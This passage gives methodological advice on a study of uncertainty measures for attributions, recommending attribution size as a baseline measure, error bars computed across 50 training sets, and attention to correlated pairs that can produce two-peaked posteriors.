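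Large attributions tend to have large errors, so the researchers should test the absolute size of the attribution as a seventh measure. An uncertainty measure that predicts errors no better than size does adds little. Attributions from the same training set also share errors, so the researchers should calculate error bars from the 50 training sets instead of treating the 40,000 attributions as independent.

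The correlated pairs are the most important part of the design because they can produce posteriors with two peaks. If nearly all the posteriors turned out close to Gaussian, choosing between entropy and variance would rarely affect which attributions a user should distrust.
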